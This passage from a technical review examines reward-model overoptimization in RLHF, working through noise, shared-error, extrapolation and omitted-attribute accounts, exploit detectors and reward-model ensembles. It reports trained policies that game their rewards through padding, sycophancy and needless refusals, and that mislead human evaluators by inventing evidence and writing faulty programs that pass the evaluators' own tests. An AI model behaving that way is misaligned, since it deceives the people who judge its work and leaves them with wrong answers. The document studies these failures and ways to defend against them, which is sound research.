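More ordinary preference data should help by reducing the reward model's errors. Halving the error variance to 0.25 would raise the expected gold score of the best of 100 responses to 2.24. On-policy data should have no special advantage, because the errors are equally large for all kinds of responses. New labels on the winning responses would correct their inflated scores, but the correction would not carry over to the next batch if errors are unrelated across responses.

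Bounding the scores should help only if their tails are heavy. A bound on each response's score blocks the construction behind the theorem, because rare responses can no longer score high enough to compensate for their rarity. With light tails, this problem does not arise. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the scores, so squashing them with a strictly increasing function would not change its choices. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounds can also cause harm where the true rewards are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because training would no longer push the policy to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

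### Whether error is independent of quality

These predictions assume that error is independent of quality, and that assumption is the weakest part of the account. If it holds, a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above any given threshold, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Selecting high scorers can therefore bring the average gold reward back to its starting level but never below it. A fall below that level is evidence that the error depends on quality.

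Gui and colleagues found one such case. They generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and used four reward models to choose among them. When the models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline. One model, Tulu, failed on MATH-500 when it was given only the answers. Its choices were most accurate at n = 4 and about six percentage points less accurate at n = 256. The top 1% of answers by score were correct about three points less often than the average answer, which independent error could not produce. The failure disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual format, so the unusual format seems to have mattered more than the missing information. Across a wider set of tasks and reward models, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

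A simple correlation between error and quality would not explain a curve that rises and then falls. If both are normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula still gives a straight line in the limit, though with a different slope. An error whose size varies with quality can bend the curve, even without heavy tails. Suppose that half of all responses are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of −1. The errors are normal and average zero for both kinds, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for good responses and 2 for bad ones:

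| Responses selected | Share that are good | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0 |
| Score above 0 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Score above 1.5 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Score above 2 | 25% | −0.49 |
| Score above 3 | 0.1% | −1.00 |

This reward model would rank a good response above a bad one 83% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Gui and colleagues prove in general that when the error is normal but its variance depends on quality, extreme selection leads to whatever quality level has the largest variance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that even with equal variances, the expected gold reward can fall without limit if worse responses have heavier-tailed errors and there is no limit to how bad a response can be.

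Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they measured, so they think some kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. They concede that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. If they are right about dependence, optimization still selects for large errors, but the noise account is incomplete without a reason why bad responses have the largest errors. One possible reason is that the worst responses are also the least like the reward model's training data, which would make extrapolation the underlying cause. Another is that the reward model has learned to reward something people don't like, in which case other reward models trained on similar data may reward it too.

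## The view that reward models share the same wrong preferences

Policies trained against different reward models often go wrong in the same way, which would be surprising if the reward models failed by chance or by guessing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. All five were sycophantic, meaning that they matched their answers to the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. On the *shared-error account*, policies go wrong in the same way because their reward models have learned the same wrong preference, which optimization then exaggerates. The similarity alone doesn't prove this, because the assistants may have learned sycophancy from their pretraining text before any reward model scored them.

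### Where a common error can come from

Reward models usually start as pretrained language models, so two of them may share associations that neither learned from preference labels. For instance, both might treat a confident tone as a sign of expertise. Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely than models from different runs. Comparing reward models with different pretraining could expose such errors. Changing only the pretraining seed might not be enough, because the models would still learn from the same text.

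Preference data can cause different reward models to make the same error even when every label is right. If the longer answers in a dataset are usually better, any reward model trained on it can learn to favor length, regardless of how it was pretrained. Length is a *spurious feature* in this case, because it predicts preference in the data but doesn't make a response better. Developers could add pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred, or remove the influence of length from the scores.

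Labelers may also prefer the wrong response. A labeler with three minutes to check two answers may choose the more confident one, and every reward model that predicts such choices accurately will favor confidence. With more comparisons from the same labelers, reward models would only learn the error more precisely. A remedy has to change the judgments, by giving labelers more time or help with checking, or by using an automatic test where one exists. Replacing the labelers with a language model may only replace one error with another. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward signal then inherits the AI judge's biases.

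Researchers could test whether a shared error comes from pretraining, the labelers or the choice of comparison pairs by changing one at a time. If the error persists in reward models with unrelated pretraining, pretraining is probably not its source. If it then disappears when experts carefully relabel the same pairs, the original labelers were responsible. If it persists after relabeling, the problem is probably the choice of pairs.

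### How optimization exaggerates a small bias

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes a flawed reward as a weighted sum:

reward = α · quality + (1 − α) · spurious component

Quality is the probability that a response is acceptable. The spurious component is something the preference data favor that has no intrinsic connection to acceptability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reward follows quality. It is unrelated to the α in Gao and colleagues' curves, which sets how steeply gold reward rises at first.

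Gans calls the worked example a two-point one, but it has three possible responses to a single prompt. With α = 0.6, they are:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Quality | Spurious component | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward looks trustworthy on samples from the reference policy. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, and it ranks about 92% of pairs of different responses correctly, because the exploit is rare. But the exploit has the highest reward. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Weakening the penalty has the following effect:

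| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of exploits | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.64 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light optimization helps because it replaces fair responses with good ones. Once few fair responses remain, the policy can raise its reward further only by replacing good responses with exploits, and each replacement gains 0.02. This produces a typical overoptimization curve, even though no response has an extreme score.

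The exploit may also resemble responses in the training data. If similar exploits made up 2% of responses to every prompt, a dataset of 50,000 pairwise comparisons would contain about 2,000 of them. A reward model that still overrated them would probably have learned to do so from the labels.

Average quality falls below its starting level here because the worst response has the largest spurious component. As with noise, a bounded spurious component independent of quality could not cause such a fall.

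The weighted sum could equally describe one reward model's random guess, so it doesn't by itself favor the shared-error account. That account also requires different reward models to have the same spurious component. If five models shared it completely, they would give identical scores, and neither averaging them nor taking the minimum would change anything. If only one of the five overrated the exploit and the others gave it a spurious component of 0.25, the exploit's average reward would be 0.40, the lowest of the three responses.

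### When the reward omits something people value

A reward can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which people value, where limited resources force trade-offs between them. An agent maximizes a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. It can always improve the proxy by taking resources from the omitted attributes, so if it settles on a final state, each of them ends up at its lowest possible value.

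In one example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute a value of 5, for a utility of 20. An agent that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1. If the other two cannot fall below zero, they end up at zero, and utility is about 14.1.

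The loss is limited in that case because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the agent will eventually push utility below any given level. The proof assumes that the proxy never changes and that the agent continues until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. It also assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when people value each further increase in an attribute less and less relative to the resources it takes.

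Several of these conditions are doubtful for language models. Developers usually stop training long before the proxy reward reaches its maximum. Many kinds of quality have a lower limit, since an answer can't be less correct than entirely wrong, although dangerous advice could do far more harm than an ordinary wrong answer. Improving one quality also doesn't always require sacrificing another, because a mediocre policy can become clearer and more accurate at the same time.

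A reward model also takes the whole response as input, so it doesn't ignore attributes the way a hand-written formula does. It is most likely to miss attributes that labelers couldn't judge, such as whether a quotation is genuine. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how neglected attributes get worse than for predicting unlimited loss. However, Gao and colleagues noted that toy experiments in the paper produced curves very similar to their own.

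### Labelers who prefer the wrong answer

Sharma and colleagues found evidence of labeler error in existing preference data, where labelers were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones in a non-negligible share of cases. Optimizing against reward models sometimes made responses more sycophantic and less truthful.

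More recent evidence suggests the bias is small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares responses in three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that human preferences uniformly favor flattery. The bias could still matter under heavy optimization, however, since a bias confined to rare responses was enough to cause the failure in Gans's example.

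Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimization makes people worse at judging responses. Their policies answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the policies were correct, but it changed the evaluators' judgments considerably:

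| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

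The question-answering policies learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence. The programming task used no learned reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The policy learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

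Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the question-answering experiments, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, according to GPT-4o. The reward models never saw the stories. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded.

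Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance rather than falling. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

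The researchers who ran the corrected experiment did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In Wen and colleagues' original study, evaluators had access to the stories, but the optimized arguments still fooled them more often. That study therefore suggests that arguments which convince a reward model that cannot check them also tend to convince a hurried person. It is much weaker evidence that standard training produces misleading policies, because the policy in the corrected experiment gained reward by becoming more accurate.

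### Why a gold model hides labeler error

Gao and colleagues cite, as an example of labeler error, a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their design cannot reproduce such a failure because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model in Gans's example had the same bias as the proxy, gold reward would rise from 0.552 to 0.640 while quality fell from 0.743 to 0.400, and the experiment would show no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues also warn that their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated.

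Labeler error cannot explain the decline observed with error-free labels. An error shared by the proxies could still have contributed, through either their pretraining or their comparisons.

Labeler error also poorly explains the results of Stiennon and colleagues, who used human judges. Their labelers disliked the heavily optimized summaries, so they could see at least some of what was wrong with them. If they had shared the reward model's mistake, their approval should have kept rising while true quality fell.

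### Which remedies could work

If this view is right, an ensemble of reward models should fail to the extent that its members share an error. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining should do better than ensembles whose members differ only in finetuning, but only against errors that come from pretraining. Ensembling should not remove exploits like the doubling of summary length in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

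Removing a bias from a reward model should reduce exploitation of that bias, but developers can remove only the biases they have identified, and further optimization may find others. The extrapolation account also predicts further exploits. If reward models share their errors, however, policies trained against different reward models should arrive at the same exploits, whereas under the extrapolation account the exploits should vary from one reward model to another.

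Fresh labels on the current policy's responses should help only where labelers can see the fault. Labelers would probably notice padding but might miss an invented quotation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates to a proxy can guarantee improvement. The guarantee requires that the person making the updates know which attributes matter most at each stage, and that the agent change the world slowly and without wasting resources. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that repeated retraining can even lead policies and evaluators to converge on the same blind spots. More labels of the original kind, or a larger reward model that fits them better, could reproduce a labeler's bias more faithfully.

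Bounded rewards should do little to prevent an exploit that scores only slightly higher than a good response. A KL penalty can limit the damage, but it doesn't distinguish exploits from real improvements. Even at λ = 0.03, which gives the highest quality in the table, the policy produces the exploit more than three times as often as the reference policy.

Eisenstein and colleagues attributed the exploits that survived their ensembles to an error that the reward models shared only on unfamiliar responses. Such an error fits both the shared-error and extrapolation accounts. Testing reward models on held-out pairs similar to the training data can partly distinguish the two. A reward model that learned from its labels to prefer flattery should favor flattering answers in these pairs too, whereas one that favors them only in responses unlike its training data is probably extrapolating badly.

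## Do exploited responses look unfamiliar to the reward model?

A response is exploited if it owes its high score to a flaw in the reward model. According to the extrapolation account, reward models fail when they extrapolate beyond their training data, so exploited responses should be unlike the responses in that data. Researchers can check this one response at a time. They have built detectors that pick out exploited responses with some success, but a detector supports the account only if it measures how much a response differs from the training responses.

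### Improbable, distant and uncertain responses

"Unfamiliar" can mean at least three things. A response is *improbable* if the reference policy would rarely write it. It is *distant* if it lies far from the training examples in the reward model's internal representation, the vector of numbers the model computes from a text before scoring it. It is *uncertain* if the reward model's estimate of its own error is large. An ordinary reward model produces only a score, so researchers have to add this estimate, for instance by training an ensemble of reward models and measuring how much their scores differ.

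Suppose a user asks for tips on sleeping better and the policy gives 20, all sensible and well written. If the reference policy has a 30% chance of ending its list after each tip, it would write exactly 20 about once in 3,000 attempts, so the response is improbable. It may still be close to the reward model's training data, which may contain plenty of sensible tips in numbered lists. The reward model's score may also have low uncertainty if longer lists usually won the comparisons in that data.

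Conversely, two medical answers can look ordinary and give different doses of the same drug. The reference policy might easily write either one, but a reward model that doesn't know the right dose should be uncertain which is better.

The extrapolation account requires the comparisons to leave the scores of exploited responses undetermined, but those responses don't strictly have to be improbable. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, the best response never appeared in the dataset, yet the comparisons determined its score. Distance and uncertainty are better signs of an undetermined score than improbability is.

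### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, searched for exploited responses in a reward model's internal representation, after changing how the model forms it. Their model compresses each prompt and response into a short vector, of 128 numbers in the best setting, and computes the score from that vector alone. Training pursues this objective:

maximize I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

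X is the text, S is the vector and Y is the labeler's choice. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors vectors that predict the labelers' choices, and the second penalizes vectors that carry other details of the text. This "information bottleneck" is meant to discard spurious features.

To build the detector, Miao and colleagues computed vectors for responses from the reference policy and from the optimized policy. They grouped the optimized policy's responses into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest reference response. Their index is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the number of responses in its cluster. For example, 900 responses at a distance of 0.1 and 100 at a distance of 5 give an index of 590, the same as 1,000 responses at a distance of 0.59. The index alone therefore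 cannot distinguish a few severe outliers from a slight shift in every response.

GPT-4 labeled the exploited responses by looking for three faults: straying from the user's request, refusing out of excessive caution, and repetition. Miao and colleagues then plotted the vectors for prompts from 16 datasets, and most of the responses that GPT-4 had labeled exploited appeared as outliers. In one run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower when the policy trained against InfoRM.

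Most of this evidence is visual. The plots use t-SNE, a method that reduces the vectors to two dimensions and preserves local neighborhoods better than long distances. A wide gap in such a plot need not be a wide gap in the representation. The group later added a more exact measure, which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, define as:

distance = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

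Here s is the response's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's vectors. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where reference responses vary little. This distance closely resembles the pessimistic penalty of Zhu and colleagues. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, a standard formula gives the chance that a reference response would lie at least as far out. The detector flags a response when that chance is below a threshold such as 1%. With four language models, the responses that GPT-4 labeled exploited had much larger distances than the same policy's other responses. Most of those other responses stayed close to the reference policy's responses.

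These distances measure how far a response is from the reference policy's responses, not from the reward model's training data. In the 2025 experiments, the reference policies were trained on ShareGPT conversations and the reward models on Anthropic's preference comparisons. An outlier is therefore a response that InfoRM represents as unlike the reference policy's usual output, but it could still resemble many responses in the preference data.

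The detector also works only with InfoRM's representation. Miao and colleagues found in 2024 that outliers in a standard reward model's representation were not necessarily exploited responses. They think the standard representation is too dispersed for the method to work. This result counts against the simplest version of the extrapolation account, because the reward models that policies exploit are usually standard ones. It doesn't refute the account, since a response can have an undetermined score without being an outlier.

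### Energy loss in the policy

A second detector uses the policy rather than the reward model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which turns one vector into another. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add up the absolute values in the vector entering the final layer and subtract the same sum for the vector leaving it. A response's *energy loss* is the average of this difference over its tokens.

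Energy loss rose during PPO training in all four language models tested, and it was highest for exploited responses. GPT-4 again labeled the dialogue responses. In one exploited response, the policy gave sound advice about soil for cacti, wished the user luck, and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors. Like the 20 sleep tips, this response is fluent but far too long.

GPT-4 could not reliably identify exploited summaries, so the researchers used InfoRM's outliers as labels for that task. The summarization results therefore show mainly that two detectors agree. To check the labels, two human experts judged 200 responses for each task, using the same descriptions of the faults. They agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue responses and with InfoRM on 95% of the summaries. These figures don't separate missed exploits from false alarms. If only 5% of the summaries were exploited,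 a detector that flagged nothing would also agree with the experts 95% of the time.

Miao and colleagues also try to explain the pattern with a theorem that higher energy loss lowers an upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. The proof is unsound as written, because one step requires a probability density to be at most 1, and that density is infinite at the only point where it isn't zero. Their measurements are more convincing. When energy loss was very high, seeing the prompt gave a language model less help in predicting the response. This is consistent with padding and generic refusals, which would suit almost any prompt.

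Ordinary responses from the trained policies also had higher energy loss than responses from the reference policy. Part of the increase therefore comes from training itself, and exploited responses differ from ordinary ones only in degree. Even so, penalizing changes in energy loss produced better policies. Human judges preferred the resulting dialogue responses to those from PPO with a KL penalty 49% of the time, preferred the KL version 19% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. If energy loss mainly tracked improvement, the penalty should have made the policy worse.

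This is evidence that energy loss helps detect exploitation, but it does little to explain why the reward model overrated the responses. A policy that padded its answers because labelers had rewarded padding could produce the same signal.

### Hidden states as an input to the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also examines the policy's hidden states, but it compares preferred responses with rejected ones rather than exploited responses with normal ones. In the policy's deeper layers, two responses had less similar hidden states on average when their preference labels differed than when their labels matched. The reward model's scores also tended to differ more between responses with less similar hidden states. These averages link hidden states to labelers' preferences, but they don't show whether hidden states could reveal an exploited response. If labelers had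 favored padding, padded responses might resemble other preferred ones.

The paper's method, R2M, gives the hidden states to the reward model instead of using them to flag responses. At each training step, an added module combines the policy's final-layer hidden states with the reward model's representation of the response. The reward model then scores several responses to each prompt, treats the highest-scoring one as preferred to the lowest-scoring one, and learns from that pair. Another loss term spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt. Only the added module and the scoring layer change, and the method needs no new human labels.

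R2M raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. In two dialogue runs, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one and 78.6% in the other. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% from ordinary training.

These gains show that a policy's hidden states contain preference information that the reward model can use. They are weaker evidence that R2M corrects exploitation, because the method learns from its own rankings. If a padded answer received the highest score in its group, the update would treat it as the best response. Policies trained with R2M also moved further from the reference policy than ordinarily trained ones but performed better, so a response that is improbable under the reference policy is not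 necessarily an exploited one.

### Exploited or merely changed

Successful training changes responses too, so a detector might flag anything that differs from the reference policy's usual output, including real improvements. The Mahalanobis test could do this. Suppose that a response's vector has 128 independent, normally distributed coordinates and that the test flags 1% of reference responses:

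| Effect of training on the vector | Responses flagged |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| Every coordinate shifts by half a standard deviation | About 33% |
| One coordinate shifts by three standard deviations | About 4% |

The second row could describe a broad improvement in quality, and the third an exploit that makes answers far too long but leaves them otherwise ordinary. The test would then flag the improvement much more often than the exploit.

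The experiments suggest that real improvements don't usually shift the vectors this much. In the 2024 work, a policy trained against InfoRM produced few outliers but still improved, winning 57% of comparisons with the reference policy on helpfulness prompts and losing 16%. In 2025, Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. Against a policy trained the same way without this penalty, the resulting Llama 2 policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 24% on helpfulness, and won 39% and lost 16% on harmlessness. This suggests that the penalty fell more heavily on exploited responses than on good ones, since an equal penalty should not have helped.

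The detectors therefore seem to do more than flag every change. But many of the responses that GPT-4 labeled normal may have barely changed, which would make them easy to classify correctly. A harder test would use only heavily changed responses, have people grade them without seeing which ones the detector flagged, and count how many good ones it had flagged. Even a modest false-alarm rate could make most flags wrong. If 5% of responses are exploited, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest, only about a third of the flagged responses are exploited.

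The labels also cover a narrow range of faults. GPT-4 checked for irrelevance, needless refusals and repetition, but not for flattery or invented evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. An information bottleneck could make fabrication harder to detect, because it discards details that don't help predict the labelers' choices. If labelers never noticed invented quotations, the vector need not record whether a quotation is genuine, and a response with an invented one could be grouped with ordinary responses.

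Outliers alone don't favor the extrapolation account either. Heavy optimization in Gans's example would also produce many responses that are unusual for the reference policy, even if the reward model had learned its error from the labels. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use a gold reward model to measure the error in each response's score, then check whether the largest errors lie far from the preference data, as the extrapolation account predicts. Miao and colleagues had a gold model in their 2024 simulated experiments, but they used GPT-4's labels to test the detector.

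## What ensembles and uncertainty penalties fix and what they leave

Developers can train several reward models on the same preference data and score each response with all of them. If the models make different mistakes, one model's inflated score counts for less, because the others probably don't share it. Such an ensemble helps less when its members make similar mistakes, so how well it works is also evidence about where the mistakes come from.

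### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward. Mean aggregation averages the scores, and minimum aggregation takes the lowest one. Variance-penalized aggregation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

reward = mean(r₁, …, r_k) − λ · variance(r₁, …, r_k)

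Suppose that five reward models score two responses as follows:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The mean favors B because one member rates it so highly. The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative rules, and both favor A. They would also reject B if it were an excellent answer and only the fifth member rated it highly.

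The conservative rules work only if the members' scores share a common zero. Training determines only the differences between scores, so each reward model can end up with a different zero for each prompt. If one member scored every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others did, the minimum would always come from that member, and the other four would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

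### How correlated errors limit an ensemble

Suppose that each member's error has variance σ² and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging k members divides the variance of the individual part by k but doesn't change the shared part:

error variance of the mean = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

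The shared part raises or lowers every member's score equally, so it has no effect on how much the members disagree. Their expected disagreement, measured as the sample variance of their scores, is:

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)

With five members and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the error variance of the mean is 0.68σ² and the expected disagreement is 0.4σ². Error shared by all members accounts for 0.6σ² of the mean's error variance, and a penalty on disagreement does not reduce it. Adding members hardly helps either, since fifty would still leave an error variance of about 0.61σ².

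In the earlier noise example, the best of 100 responses had an expected gold score of 2.05 with one reward model and 2.39 with five independent ones. If the five models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the score is only 2.17, and adding more members cannot raise it above 2.20. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 raises the score to 2.31 with the same five members. Making the members less alike therefore raises the score much more than adding similar ones.

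### Evidence for conservative aggregation

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. Each ensemble had five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

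With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the single reward models' average with clean labels, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Among the ensembles, only mean aggregation with noisy labels led to overoptimization. Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. With that penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best even after 10,000 steps of training with noisy labels.

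These results seem to favor the conservative rules, but plain averaging was responsible for much of the improvement. Coste and colleagues also measured how often a response obtained with an ensemble had a higher gold score than one obtained with a single reward model. If the ensemble made no difference, the figure would be 50%. With noisy labels, the results included:

| Proxy size | Optimization method | Mean | Variance penalty |
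|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging alone produced most of the gain under best-of-n at every proxy size. The variance penalty made a larger difference under PPO, where averaging the smallest proxies without it achieved almost nothing.

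Disagreement also grew during PPO. With clean labels, the variance among the members' scores nearly tripled when the policy optimized their mean. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5, but it grew by only about 20% under a variance penalty. If errors were equally variable for every response, optimizing the mean would not have produced this growth. The policy was moving toward responses that the members scored less consistently, as the extrapolation account predicts.

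### Evidence that plain averaging is enough

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and combined them in ensembles of five. They compared finetune ensembles with pretrain ensembles, whose members came from different pretraining runs, and used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, to judge the results. When the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summaries beat the reference policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble.

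The two ensemble figures are for mean aggregation. Subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5% for the pretrain ensemble, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. These conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on the summarization task. With the smallest models, for example, subtracting the standard deviation raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

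Simple noise can account for most of the difference between the two kinds of ensemble. The formula for the error variance of an average also applies to the variance of whole scores. If scores are normally distributed, the correlation between two reward models' scores equals the share of one model's best-of-n gain that the other confirms. For the largest models, this share was 89% for pairs from the same pretraining run and 76% for pairs from different runs. Averaging five models would therefore reduce the standard deviation of the scores by about 5% in a finetune ensemble and 10% in a pretrain ensemble. The expected gain in gold reward rises in inverse proportion, by about 5% and 11%. The pretrain ensemble's advantage over a single model should thus be about 2.3 times the finetune ensemble's advantage. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

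| Reward model size | Ratio of advantages predicted from noise | Ratio measured with T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 770 million | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 billion | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The close match suggests that ensembles improve best-of-64 mainly by averaging out individual errors. Those errors could still be related to unfamiliar responses, because independent errors on unfamiliar responses would also partly cancel. But the candidates are all ordinary samples from the reference policy, and averaging leaves little of the improvement that needs a more elaborate explanation.

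Reinforcement learning is a better test of protection against unfamiliar responses. Under the weakest KL penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used for reward models of every size, the average T5-XXL scores were:

| Reward used for training | Summaries, 220 million | Summaries, 3 billion | Dialogue, 220 million | Dialogue, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −1.78 | 1.73 | −0.35 | 2.32 |
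| Finetune ensemble, mean | −1.31 | 2.36 | 0.04 | 2.48 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean − standard deviation | −1.19 | 2.17 | 0.24 | 2.40 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | −0.82 | 2.37 | 1.22 | 2.55 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean − standard deviation | −0.96 | 2.40 | 0.64 | 2.53 |

With the smallest reward models, every policy in the table was overoptimized, since the same reward gave a higher T5-XXL score under a stronger KL penalty. A conservative rule should have been most useful there, but it helped the finetune ensembles only a little and made the pretrain ensembles worse. Using members from different pretraining runs helped far more than the conservative rule in three of the four columns, but made almost no difference to the mean for summaries with the largest models.

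Under best-of-n, both sets of experiments suggest that most of the gain comes from reducing noise. Under PPO, their results differ, possibly because of the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their labels at random and trained each ensemble member on them for five epochs. The members could have memorized the wrong labels in different ways, which would make their disagreement unusually informative. The penalties also differ, since subtracting the variance penalizes large disagreements more heavily than subtracting the standard deviation. Neither explanation accounts for why disagreement grew when the labels were clean, so that growth remains good evidence that reward models become less consistent as the policy moves.

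### Disagreement as a warning of error

A penalty on disagreement works only if reward models disagree more about the responses they misjudge. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found only a weak relationship between disagreement and error. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons in a summarization dataset and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and compared the members' disagreement about each pair with the ensemble's error.

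The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three members and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label, on the theory that labels are most useful where the members disagree. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

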